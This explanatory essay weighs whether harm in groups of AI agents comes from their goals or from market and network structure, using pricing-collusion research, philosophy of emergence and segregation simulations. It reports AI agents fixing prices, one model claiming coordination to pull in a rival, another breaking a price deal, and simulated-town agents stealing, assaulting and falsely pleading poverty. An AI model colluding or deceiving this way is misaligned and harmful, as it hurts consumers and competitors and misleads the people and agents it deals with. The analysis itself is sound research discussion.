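# Do harmful outcomes in groups of AI agents come from the agents' goals or from how they interact?

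## Two explanations of the same harmful outcome

An AI agent is a program that works on a task with little step-by-step direction from a person. Most current agents run on a large language model, a system that has learned from a huge amount of text how to continue the text it is given. This lets it read a description of a situation and write down an action. Companies now use such agents in markets, auctions and teams that write software, where they interact with other agents. In experiments, groups of agents have kept prices high, escalated simulated conflicts and copied one another's cheating.

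Researchers explain harmful outcomes in groups of AI agents in two ways. One explanation is that the harm comes from the agents' goals or habits. The other is that it comes from how their interactions are set up: which agents meet, what each can see, and what the rules reward. The difference matters in practice because retraining an agent and redesigning a market are different jobs, usually done by different people.

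Pricing is the easiest case to think about. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer report in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised 2026) that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have already adopted generative AI tools to set prices.

In a simple example, two shops sell similar goods and let AI agents set their prices. In each round, both agents choose a low or a high price at the same time. Each then sees the other's choice and its own shop's profit.

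| | B charges low | B charges high |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges low** | A earns 4, B earns 4 | A earns 8, B earns 2 |
| **A charges high** | A earns 2, B earns 8 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

If the shops met only once, A would earn more by charging the low price whatever B did. It would earn 4 instead of 2 if B charged the low price, and 8 instead of 6 if B charged the high one. The same holds for B. When both charge the low price, neither gains by changing its price alone, and economists call this the competitive price. Any price above it is supracompetitive. Most of the experiments on AI sellers use a more detailed version of this market, in which a unit costs the seller 1, the competitive price is about 1.47, and a single owner of both shops would charge about 1.92.

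In explicit collusion, sellers agree to keep prices high through meetings or messages. In tacit collusion, they reach the same prices without agreeing or communicating, only by watching what the others charge. Fish and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" more loosely, for any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. Their definition has to leave open what the algorithms aim at, because algorithms with quite different goals can produce a high price.

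### Four accounts of one price record

Suppose two agents, whose owners asked them only to make a profit, gradually raise their prices over a hundred rounds and then charge the high price for two hundred more. At least four explanations fit this behaviour.

According to the coordination explanation, the agents aim for a high joint price. They would keep their prices high even in a round they knew was the last, when rivals could no longer retaliate against undercutting, and they would probably use a message channel if they had one. The remedy is to change that aim by retraining the model, replacing it or giving it different instructions.

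On the retaliation account, each agent cares about its own shop's profit and nothing else, but it expects the other to answer a price cut. The arithmetic is short. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight an agent gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's, so that 0 means total impatience and values near 1 mean great patience. Charging high forever is worth 6/(1 − δ). Undercutting once brings 8, and if the rival then charges low for good, 4 in every later round, which comes to 8 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Staying high pays whenever

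δ ≥ (8 − 6)/(8 − 4) = 0.5.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prove the general condition for collusion to last. Both sellers must be at least as patient as the gain from undercutting divided by the gap between the undercutting profit and the competitive profit. No one in this account wants a cartel, so an order to stop conspiring would not apply to anything the sellers are doing. The natural remedy is to change the gain from undercutting, for instance with damages that grow with the overcharge.

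In the exploration account, prices can stay high because learning programs stop experimenting too soon, without any cartel or threat. A simple program might keep a running estimate of what each price earns, usually choosing the best one but occasionally trying another, less often as time passes. Early on, it might try the low price while its rival also charges the low price, and earn 4. Later, it might try the high price while its rival charges the high price, and earn 6. If it then stops experimenting, its estimate for the low price will stay at 4, even though a low price would now earn 8. Keppo and colleagues point to earlier studies of such programs in which small differences in the exploration rule changed the outcome. On this account, the remedy is a better learning rule. Hiding the rival's prices would have no effect, because the program doesn't use them.

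The market account attributes high prices to the setting, in which two sellers can each see all of the other's prices. Many kinds of agent would end up charging high prices in that setting, so the remedy is more sellers or less visibility. Keppo and colleagues extend their formula to cover visibility. If the rival notices a price cut only with probability ρ, the minimum discount factor needed to sustain the high price in the example rises to 1/(1 + ρ). That is 0.5 when the rival notices every cut and 0.67 when it notices half of them. When it notices none, no amount of patience is enough. An agent with a discount factor of 0.6 would therefore hold the high price under full visibility and undercut under half visibility, without any change in the agent. The market account and the retaliation account are not strictly alternatives, because the high price depends on both patience and visibility,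 and a regulator could prevent it by reducing either one enough.

A record of steady high prices can't show which explanation is right, because the explanations differ mainly over what would happen after a price cut, and no seller made one. Testing remedies gives only limited help. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested three on sellers running on the model DeepSeek-V3.1. A warning in the agents' instructions lowered prices but left some above the competitive level, expected damages brought them close to it, and an extra seller that priced at random pushed them below the competitive benchmark for the enlarged market. But an extra seller can lower prices under almost any of the explanations, so this result doesn't identify the cause. Warnings can also have a stronger effect than they did in Garra's test. When Keppo and colleagues gave an anti-collusion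 instruction to agents running on GPT-5-mini, prices fell nearly to cost.

### Dispositions, goals and structure

A few definitions help distinguish the two explanations. A disposition is an agent's stable tendency to act in a certain way in given circumstances. A goal is a disposition to choose actions in order to bring about a particular outcome. The difference between a goal and a habit appears when circumstances change. If charging high prices stops being profitable, an agent with profit as its goal changes its prices, while an agent with a habit of charging high prices continues to do so. A learning rule, the procedure by which an agent adjusts later actions to earlier results, is also a disposition. An instruction is text written to direct an agent's actions, and it may not produce the disposition its author intended.

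The interaction structure is which agents meet each other, what each one can see, what order they act in, how many there are and what the rules reward. A collective outcome is a property of the group that no single agent has, such as the market price or the level of conflict.

According to the exploration account, the harm comes from the agents but not from their goals. The program in that example seeks profit, as its owner wished, but does so badly. Evidence that the fault lies in the agents is therefore often too weak to show that they have the wrong goals.

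Goals are also hard to establish. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out that an observer can describe any system with outputs as if it pursued a goal. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the description "aims at 20 degrees". They cite a classical result from research on inferring goals from behaviour, which is that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Ruling out such empty descriptions therefore requires something besides the behaviour. One common candidate, which they trace to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is whether attributing a goal to the system helps to explain or predict what it does. By that standard, the coordination account has to predict something that the retaliation account does not, such as a high price in a known final round.

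### What "emergent" means

Social scientists met this problem in agent-based models long before language models existed. An agent-based model is a simulation in which the modeller specifies many agents, their rules, their surroundings and their connections. The computer then updates everything round after round while the researcher observes the group. Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods is the famous example. A market of AI sellers is similar, except that nobody can write down the rule a language model follows.

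People who run such simulations often call the results emergent. The useful sense of the word comes from Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*. A property of a whole system is weakly emergent if it follows from the rules governing the parts, together with the starting conditions and any outside influences, but only by way of simulation. Bedau's illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a moment before, and a living cell survives if two or three were. A certain pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, starts to grow and throw off debris. Does it grow forever? The rule and the starting pattern fix the answer completely, and yet the known way to get it is to let the grid run. (It settles down after 1,103 steps.)

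Bedau holds that a weakly emergent property has no shorter derivation, so the difficulty isn't due to human ignorance, and even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. He contrasts weak emergence with strong emergence, in which the whole acts on its parts with a power that does not come from the parts' own activity, an idea he finds "uncomfortably like magic". Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, adds the condition that the resulting pattern must be compressible, meaning that it has a description much shorter than a full list of what happened. "Both sellers settle on the high price" meets this condition, but a random-looking jumble of prices would not, even if only a simulation could produce it.

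By this definition, the high price in the retaliation account is not emergent, because it can be derived in a few lines of algebra. The high price between two language models plausibly is emergent. But calling a price emergent does not settle what caused it. The rules that generate it include the agents' dispositions as well as the market's design, so emergent collusion can still be partly due to the agents.

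### Where an AI agent ends

To distinguish agents from structure, we have to know where an agent ends, which is hard with AI sellers. The system that sets the price consists of a trained model, whose weights (the numbers produced by training) stay fixed during the experiment; a prompt, the text the model receives before each decision; a history of past prices; and often notes the model wrote in earlier rounds. Other agents also have tools, such as a search engine or a program for running code.

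The notes affect how well an agent sets prices. When Fish and colleagues tested a single seller with no competitor, it found the most profitable price in all 12 runs. When they erased its notes after every round, it found that price in 6 of 12. That result fits the argument of Clark and Chalmers, in *The Extended Mind* (1998), that things outside the skull can be part of a mind if they play the right role. Their example is a man with memory loss who relies on a notebook the way others rely on recall. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers goes further for AI and argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to one conversation's memory, rather than to the model or the hardware, and on that view two shops using the same model employ two different agents.

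Engineers draw the line between an agent and its surroundings wherever their work requires. *SIA* (2026), on agents that improve themselves, treats the prompt and the tool-handling code as part of the agent. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) puts memory and tools in the "interaction architecture", along with who can address whom and who acts when, because changing them can alter how local responses add up to a group result. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment, a rule reproduced in the study notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Under this rule, the notes an agent writes for itself are part of the agent, but a fixed prompt is not.

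Keppo and colleagues ran pairs of sellers on one open model and varied the discount factor stated in the prompt, which tells an agent how patient to be. Prices settled an average of 22% above the competitive level over ten runs when both sellers were given 0.95, and at the competitive level when both were given 0. These results fit two explanations. If the prompt counts as part of the agent, the agents' goals explain the high price, because the goals changed while the market stayed the same. But if the agent is only the model's weights, the agents were identical throughout, and the difference came from their circumstances.

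Abel and colleagues would regard neither as a mistake. They recall Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick, who may count the stick as part of the body or as an object in the hand, depending on the activity. They argue that important quantities describing an agent can change with the boundary. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) gives a reason to expect this in language models, since such an agent's goals can be in its weights, its current context or an external memory. In one case, however, the choice of boundary makes no difference. When Keppo and colleagues paired a patient seller with an impatient one, prices rose only 10% above the competitive level. The patient seller's rival had changed, while its model and instruction were the same as before. A rival is part of a seller's surroundings wherever one draws the boundary.

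An agent's instructions and its goal are also separate things. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 sellers that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". The average price was 1.685, against 1.689 without that sentence, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes. This result doesn't necessarily contradict the patience experiment, because the two instructions differ a good deal in strength. An agent told to use a discount factor of 0 is being told to ignore the future, whereas an agent that prefers earlier profit could still have a factor of 0.9, well above the 0.5 that sustains the high price in the table. The two experiments also used different models and wording.

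The word "deployment" avoids part of the disagreement because it covers the model, its prompt, its memory, its tools, and the form in which it receives information and acts, without specifying which of these make up the agent. Experimenters can then report which parts they changed and which they kept fixed. In the patience experiment, for example, raising the stated discount factor from 0 to 0.95 in both prompts raised the average price from 1.47 to 1.80, with the weights and market unchanged.

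## The view that the agents' dispositions explain the outcome

Rules and networks affect an outcome only through what the agents do. Letting two sellers see each other's prices can keep prices high if each expects the other to retaliate against a price cut, but it has no effect if the sellers are learning programs that ignore their rivals' prices. The visibility of prices is therefore only part of the explanation for high prices.

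An agent also carries its goals into new settings, even when the rules of the old one no longer apply. An agent that wants a high joint price in one market will want it in the next, and if it can't send messages there, it may look for another way to coordinate, such as raising its own price first and waiting for others to follow. If a company runs one model in thousands of places, a harmful goal would be present in all of them.

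Experiments also support this view. In one from 2026, replacing one model with another under the same rules changed whether everyone in a simulated town survived or everyone died, so the rules alone did not determine the outcome.

### Methodological individualism

The general form of this view is older than AI. Methodological individualism is the thesis that social scientists should explain social outcomes in terms of individuals, their properties and their interactions. Its opponents, the holists, accept some explanations of one social fact directly by another, such as explaining a country's crime rate by its unemployment rate. The dispute is about explanation, so someone can believe that a society consists only of people and still think that some good explanations of it don't mention individuals.

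Individualists disagree about what an explanation may mention besides the agents' dispositions. This table lists four positions, each of which allows more than the one above it.

| What an explanation may mention | Example about people | Example about the two shops |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals and the traits each has on its own | Hard-working people make a country rich | Both sellers are patient |
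| Also their physical surroundings | Farmers move away when the soil fails | Each unit takes costly materials to make |
| Also their relations, including social roles | A buyer stays loyal to one seller | Each seller sees the other's price cuts |
| Also social entities, such as laws and firms | A tax discourages saving | A regulator fines overcharging |

Few individualists today would stop at the first or second grade. John Watkins, who defended the thesis in the 1950s, already allowed relations and social roles. Karl Popper also allowed institutions, provided they only limit what people can do, as physical obstacles do. Such an institution can be necessary for an outcome without being its active cause, just as a fire started by a spark needs the oxygen in the room.

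The example of the two shops refutes the first grade of this view. Equally patient sellers may hold the high price or undercut each other, depending on how often each notices the other's price cuts, which is a relation between the sellers rather than a disposition of either one.

At the third grade, an individualist explanation can include who can see whom, who meets whom and who acts first, all of which are also part of the interaction structure. The fourth grade adds the rules and what they reward. An individualist and a structuralist could then explain the high price in the same words and disagree only about what to call the explanation.

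The fourth grade rules something out only because of Popper's condition that only individuals are active. Many agent-based models break this condition. In Hamill and Gilbert's model of a financial economy, a regulator influences the banks, so one institution acts on another. In other models the agents are themselves firms, political parties or states. Some individualists accept even these models, on the grounds that a firm can act for reasons much as a person does. It is then hard to say what the thesis rules out.

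### Structure as the agents interpret it

In *On the Connection Between Agent-Based Simulation and Methodological Individualism*, Di Iorio and Chen reply that critics have mistaken the crudest version of individualism for all of it. They distinguish an atomistic tradition, which treats society as the sum of its members, from one that runs from David Hume and Adam Smith to Popper and accepts that norms, language and prices constrain people. The atomistic tradition produced the social contract theories of the Continental Enlightenment and survives in much of conventional economics. Di Iorio and Chen point out that even a social contract presupposes a shared language.

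In their account, the individualists were really arguing against the belief that something above people controls history, whether divine will or "the economic structure". The individualists hold instead that the ultimate causes of social phenomena are the actions of self-determined individuals. Constraints also result from such actions. A high market price, for example, limits what a buyer can do, but it is the unintended result of what many people did. A constraint never works mechanically, because its effect depends on how the person facing it interprets it.

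This version can still be tested, because if interpretation matters, two models should sometimes react differently to the same rule. In the earlier pricing experiments, warnings against collusion lowered prices much further with one model than with another. This is only weak support, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

But the defence doesn't fit some AI agents well. A simple learning program doesn't interpret anything, and its rewards change its behaviour mechanically. A language model may do something closer to interpreting, but if it seeks profit because it was prompted to, it is hardly self-determined. By Di Iorio and Chen's own reasoning, the ultimate cause would then seem to be the person who wrote the prompt.

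### Group facts that the members do not settle

The philosopher Brian Epstein (2011) raises a different objection in *Agent-Based Modeling and the Fallacies of Individualism*. (He is not Joshua Epstein, whose slogan is that whoever has not grown an outcome has not explained it.) Brian Epstein distinguishes what causes a fact from what the fact consists in. A hot pot causes the water in it to warm, but the warming consists in changes in the water's molecules. Individualists usually assume that facts about a group consist in facts about its members.

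His counterexample is the average age of a university's first-year class, which can change without anything happening to the students themselves. Suppose the class has four students, aged 17, 18, 19 and 20, who spend the day in a lecture hall. The class's average age is 18.5. During the day, the parents of the two youngest withdraw them from the university, and the average rises to 19.5. The parents of the oldest then do the same, and it falls to 19. When the 17-year-old's parents change their minds, it falls to 18. Finally, the trustees dissolve the university, and there is no average.

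An individualist could answer that parents and trustees are people too, and include them. But Epstein also points out that whether an insurance company owes $100 million for hurricane damage depends partly on how badly buildings were damaged. Similarly, a bakery consists of ovens and flour as well as bakers.

Like the insurance debt, an overcharge depends on more than the agents themselves. If two sellers charge 1.80, whether that is above the competitive price also depends on what a unit costs and how much buyers want it. If the cost rises far enough, 1.80 stops being an overcharge, even though the sellers and their goals haven't changed. So an auditor who knew everything about the agents still couldn't tell whether the market was overcharging. But the objection doesn't settle what caused the price, which may well have been the sellers' goals. Epstein also grants that some group facts depend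 only on the people present, such as an audience bunching together at the back of a hall.

### What should happen when the setting changes

An auditor can use this view to predict what will happen when the agents or the structure change. If the agents' dispositions explain an outcome, it should recur when the same agents are put in a different structure and disappear when different agents replace them in the original structure.

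The prediction is only worth testing if someone describes the disposition beforehand. Otherwise, "colludes with one visible rival and competes with five" would count as a disposition, and a long enough list of such descriptions would fit any result. A goal is a better candidate than a list because researchers can use it to predict behaviour in settings nobody has tried. They can establish a goal in advance by observing behaviour. They also look for goals inside the model with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from the model's internal activations.

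Two groups of experiments from 2026 appear to support the prediction. The strength of that support depends on whether the rules stayed the same, how many runs there were, and whether the prompt had already given the agents the aim.

### Price agreements between vending machines

In Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, ordering stock, bargaining with suppliers and setting prices. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email one another. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got three rivals, running on Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to the website Claude World. Inc. reports that it told one rival it was already coordinating with another. Afterwards it wrote, "My pricing coordination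 worked!", according to Futurism.

All four models were in the same market, so the market alone can't explain why Opus 4.6 was the one to organise the agreement. But a price agreement also needs members, and three other models from three companies joined. Willingness to join such an agreement looks much less specific to one model than willingness to propose it.

Part of the aim came from the prompt, which was to do whatever it took to end the year with as much money as possible. The prompt did not specify a method. Profit was therefore the owner's goal, and the model came up with the cartel by itself as a means to it.

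A single episode can't show how often this happens. The main Vending-Bench 2 score, which Epoch AI notes is averaged over five runs per model, measures the money a model earns running its business alone. Later posts by Andon Labs give more evidence. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models did. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

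This comes closest to what the prediction requires, because the difference between the two models appeared in more than one setting. The result is still modest, because a gap at least as wide as 9 to 4 would occur by chance about one time in ten if both models formed cartels equally often. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to make proposals. Andon Labs adjusted for this and found that Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was still more than double that of Opus 4.8.

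A later Arena contest shows why a proposal to fix prices is weak evidence of a cartel goal. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran the machines, and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026), all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol then charged $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin to be the cheapest. An agent that wanted a high joint price would have kept the agreement. Sol's conduct fits the goal given in the prompt, which was to maximise its own profit.

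### Five simulated towns

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) compared models in a simulated town with more than 40 locations and ten inhabitants. The agents could talk, write, vote on laws and trade credits, and they could also punch, steal and burn down buildings. They constantly lost energy, had to spend credits to recharge, and died if their energy reached zero. Each of the five towns ran for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. The crime counts below come from Emergence AI's own summary, *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

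| Model driving the agents | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| All four, mixed | 352 | 3 |

The Grok town died out within about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents broke almost no rules, but they failed to do what was needed to stay alive and were dead within a week. The Claude town added 32 articles to its constitution, but it also had the most confirmed deception, so its crime count alone makes it look better behaved than it was. When Akkil and colleagues checked the agents' pleas for money against the record of credits, they found 18 cases in the Claude town, and three in the Gemini town, of an agent claiming to have nothing while holding credits.

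Akkil and colleagues kept the map, roles, rules, tools and starting credits the same in all five towns, which is better control than the vending contests offer. They ran each version several times and found the same broad pattern, but their figures come from one run of each. The differences between towns are good evidence that the choice of model matters in a town with this design, but they can't show how much the design contributed, because all five towns shared it. The researchers go further when they define their crime measure, attributing a high count under identical rules to the model "rather than to environmental conditions". That doesn't follow, because a town that made crime less useful might have had few crimes with any of the models. Elsewhere in the paper, they decline to make causal claims about the models.

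The prompts also supplied some of the aims. Every agent read that punching others was one way to restore its "influence" and that physical violence was criminal. One agent, Anchor, was a conflict mediator with instructions to "manufacture productive conflict" and to use physical confrontations. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, rebuilt the town with only Grok agents. Anchor committed 90% of the crimes in one study, and three runs under identical rules in another ranged from 0 to 33 crimes. The Claude agents had the same role descriptions but committed no crimes, so the instructions were not sufficient to cause the violence, though they may have been necessary for much of it.

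The mixed town tests the prediction more directly because it gave each model new neighbours. Akkil and colleagues compared the percentage of each model's actions that involved violence, theft or destruction.

| Model | Among copies of itself | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

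The Gemini agents' behaviour depended largely on the model, but the Grok agents' did not, and the researchers suggest that more law-abiding neighbours restrained them. However, the Grok average covers all ten roles in the Grok town and only three in the mixed town: the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. Anchor's role, the most violent in the Grok town, went to a Gemini agent that committed three offences. Some of Grok's improvement may therefore come from no longer having that role.

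The small rise for Claude can be traced to Kade, a "risk researcher" who committed no offences in 1,826 actions in the Claude town but three in 4,122 actions in the mixed one. On the tenth day, after a Gemini agent, Flora, had twice burned down Kade's home and the shared library, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct shifts towards the norms of those around it. It could equally be a fixed disposition to retaliate, which the Claude town never triggered because nobody there burned anything down.

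## The view that the interaction structure explains the outcome

On the structuralist view, the interaction structure explains most of the outcome, and the agents' dispositions matter little as long as they stay within a broad range. The Grok agents' better behaviour in the mixed town fits this view, though their different roles may account for some of the change.

The view predicts that a collective outcome will stay the same when different agents work in the same structure, and will change when the same agents work in a different one. The first prediction can't hold for every replacement of agents, because survival differed between the single-model towns. A structuralist therefore has to say in advance which replacements should leave the outcome unchanged, and how to measure the outcome. The best evidence for the view comes from simulations older than language models, in which a researcher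 can change an agent's goal by editing one line of code.

### Schelling's board

The economist Thomas Schelling placed two types of agents on a board like a checkerboard and left some cells empty. An agent's neighbours are the agents in the eight cells around it, or in fewer cells at the edge. *Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited* (Pancs and Vriend, 2003) describes the basic version, in which an agent is content if no more than half of its neighbours are of the other type. Discontented agents take turns in an arbitrary order, and each moves to the nearest empty cell where it would be content. The process stops when no agent wants to move.

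The table follows eight agents on a board of three rows and four columns. A dot marks an empty cell.

| Move | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | X X O O | O · · X | · X O · | Six of the eight agents are discontented |
| 1 | X · O O | O · · X | X X O · | The second X in the top row moves to the bottom left |
| 2 | · · O O | O · · X | X X O X | The X in the top corner moves to the bottom right |
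| 3 | · · O O | · O · X | X X O X | The O on the left edge moves one cell inwards |
| 4 | · · O O | · O O X | X X · X | The O in the bottom row moves up |
| 5 | · · O O | · O O · | X X X X | The X on the right edge moves into the gap |
| 6 | · O O O | · · O · | X X X X | An O moves up, and everyone is content |

At the start, an average of 21% of an agent's neighbours were of its own type. By the end the average was 79%, although every agent would have been content with 50%. Two of the moves made content agents discontented. Move 1 took away the corner X's only neighbour of its own type, and move 5 left one O with only two of its five neighbours of its own type. On a large board, such effects can spread far from a few discontented agents.

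No agent on this board aims for segregation, but none minds it either, because an agent surrounded only by its own type is as content as one in an evenly mixed neighbourhood. Schelling's result therefore doesn't show whether this indifference causes the segregation.

### Agents that prefer a mixed neighbourhood

Pancs and Vriend tested this by changing the agents' preference. In their second version, agents most prefer an even mix, then a majority of their own type, then a majority of the other type. They ran each version 1,000 times on a board of 25 cells, with ten agents of each type. Complete segregation occurred in 91% of runs with Schelling's preference and 98% with the preference for an even mix. Zhang (2004), in *Residential segregation in an all-integrationist world*, reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical version of the model.

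The remaining bias drives the result. When no evenly mixed cell is free, these agents prefer a large majority to a small minority, and their moves gradually use up the mixed cells. In a third version, Pancs and Vriend removed the bias, so that an agent with 70% of its own type around it was as content as one with 30%. On a board of 10,000 cells, the agents then ended up in a pattern that looked almost random.

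Pancs and Vriend also put the same agents on a ring, where there are no empty cells and a mover squeezes in between two others. Even the unbiased agents segregated completely in every run. Pancs and Vriend prove that this is the only possible long-run result for a ring of any size, provided each type has more members than an agent has neighbours on one side. This happens because a ring with two solid blocks always has evenly mixed places at the two borders between the blocks. Each mover goes to a border and pushes the agents already there back into their own block. With 20 agents and four neighbours on each side, only four agents at a time have the even mix that all 20 want.

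| What the agents prefer | Small board | Ring of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At most half of the other type | Complete segregation in 91% of runs | Complete segregation in every run |
| An even mix, but own majority over own minority | Complete segregation in 98% of runs | Complete segregation in every run |
| An even mix, with no bias | Much less segregation | Complete segregation in every run |

The structuralist prediction that replacing the agents changes nothing therefore holds on the ring but fails on the board. Teaching agents to value mixing would not have helped on the board either, unless it also removed the bias.

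### Agents that want to be outnumbered

Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg ran an even more extreme test in *Segregation That No One Seeks* (2012). They scattered 498 agents of three types over a grid of 1,225 cells whose opposite edges were joined. An agent was content only if its own type made up less than a third of the agents it could see. They varied how far agents could see, from one cell to the whole grid, and ran each setting 100 times.

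Agents that saw fewer than about five cells in each direction never settled, and formed only tiny clusters that soon dissolved. With a wider view, they always settled, usually in clusters of their own type. The clusters grew to about 33 agents as the radius of vision increased, then shrank once the agents could see nearly everything. At full visibility the segregation disappeared, because each type was exactly a third of what every agent saw and so no agent was ever content.

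An agent that wants to be outnumbered can still live among its own kind, because its preference applies to a wider area than its immediate surroundings. With a radius of eight, it sees up to 197 cells, but only 49 of them lie within a radius of four. Even if its own type filled all 49, that would be just a quarter of the wider area. Two agents of the same type that stand close together also see almost the same surroundings, so a place that suits one usually suits the other. In a sense these agents got what they wanted, since each was in a minority within the area it cared about, and the segregation appeared at a smaller scale that their preference didn't cover.

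Muldoon and colleagues conclude that one can't tell from the clusters what the agents want, because agents with opposite preferences can produce similar clusters. A result that appears under many different assumptions is usually reassuring, but here it makes the cause harder to identify. The cause of the steady high prices is hard to identify for the same reason.

### A dispute over the form of the preference

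Schelling's agents react only when the share of like neighbours crosses a cut-off. In 2006 the sociologists Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare argued that segregation depends on this cut-off. They thought real people also respond to small changes, and in their simulation agents that did so stayed mixed. If they were right, predicting whether a city will segregate would require knowing exactly how its residents react to each small change, not only that they tend to prefer their own group.

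The dispute turned on how much chance enters into people's moves. In Bruch and Mare's model, the probability of moving to place j is

e^(βF(x_j)) / Σ_k e^(βF(x_k)),

where x is the share of like neighbours there, F(x) is how desirable that makes the place, and the sum runs over all the places available. The number β is the strength of the preference relative to chance. With a threshold preference, F is 1 if at least half the neighbours are alike and 0 otherwise. With a linear preference, F is simply x.

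Suppose an agent chooses between a place with 40% similar neighbours and one with 60%. If β is 1, an agent with a threshold picks the less desirable place 27% of the time, and an agent with a linear preference picks it 45% of the time. If β is 55, even the agent with the linear preference picks it only about once in 60,000 choices.

Bruch and Mare reported that linear preferences kept the population mixed at every value of β they tried, up to 55. Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2007) rebuilt the model in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change* and found that this was true only when β was about 1 or less. They measured segregation with an index that runs from 0, when every district has the same mix, to 1, when no district is shared. Raising β from 1 to 55 increased the index by 0.53 for linear preferences and by 0.25 for threshold preferences. At the same β, the index differed less between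 the two kinds of preference, by 0.11 when β was 1 and by 0.17 when it was 55.

Van de Rijt and colleagues also solved a simple case with two neighbourhoods. If one group makes up a share m of the first neighbourhood, and the other group the same share of the second, the share in the next round is

m′ = e^(βm) / (e^(βm) + e^(β(1−m))).

An even split is always an equilibrium, but it isn't always stable. Near an even split, a surplus of one percentage point becomes about β/2 points after one round, so it shrinks if β is below 2 and grows if β is above 2. When β is 3, the neighbourhoods settle at about 93 to 7.

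In their reply, *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation* (2008), Bruch and Mare acknowledged an error in their code and accepted that linear preferences can segregate a population, but maintained that the form of the preferences matters. Weak threshold preferences segregate a population more than weak linear ones do, because a single odd move rarely changes how desirable a place is to anyone else. With strong preferences, linear agents segregate faster, but Bruch and Mare showed that both forms reach the same level of segregation if the simulation runs long enough.

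Bruch and Mare's reply also contains a result that is a problem for structuralists. They took preferences from a 1992 survey in Detroit, in which white respondents preferred areas with more white residents and Black respondents preferred mixed areas. When each simulated group had its own preferences, the city became highly segregated. Segregation was also very high when both groups had the white respondents' preferences, but the segregation index was only about 0.1 when both had the Black respondents' preferences. The city and its rules were the same in all three simulations, so the differences in segregation came from the residents' preferences.

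This also counts against Muldoon and colleagues' broader claim that a population will tend to segregate whenever all its members base their decisions on the same property, whatever their attitude to it. The Detroit preferences for mixing were broader than those in the earlier models. At least 85% of Black respondents would live in areas anywhere from 29% to 86% white, so one family's arrival or departure did not make an area unacceptable. The exact form of a preference matters less than Bruch and Mare first thought, but its strength and content matter a great deal.

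### A norm that almost nobody believes in

In Schelling's model, the agents at least have preferences about the neighbourhoods that become segregated. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) simulates a population that comes to enforce a norm most of its members oppose. A few "true believers" always follow the norm, and pressure others when too few comply. Everyone else privately rejects it, but with less conviction. In each round, agents see how many neighbours follow the norm and how many enforce it, then decide whether to do either themselves. Some disbelievers comply and also start enforcing the norm, to make their compliance look sincere.

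Centola and colleagues found that the norm cannot take over when everyone sees everyone else, but can when agents see only their immediate neighbours. For example, suppose there are ten believers among 1,000 agents, and a disbeliever gives in once a quarter of the agents it sees are pressing it. If everyone sees everyone, believers are about 1% of the agents a disbeliever sees, so nobody gives in. If each agent sees only eight neighbours and the believers live close together, a disbeliever beside them might see three believers out of eight, or 38%. It then gives in and starts pressing its own neighbours, who may give in too.

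For the same reason, a small cluster of believers can spread a belief that a larger number of scattered believers cannot. Adding a few random long-distance connections stops the spread, because neighbours then have fewer contacts in common.

Marchionni and Ylikoski, in *Generative Explanation and Individualism in Agent-Based Simulation*, use this model to argue against methodological individualism. Centola and colleagues varied the shape of the network, the number and clustering of believers, and how much agents could see of one another's behaviour. Each affected whether the norm spread, and each has a realistic counterpart in society. But no individual has a network shape or a degree of clustering, and Marchionni and Ylikoski argue that visibility is also a relation between agents rather than a property of one agent.

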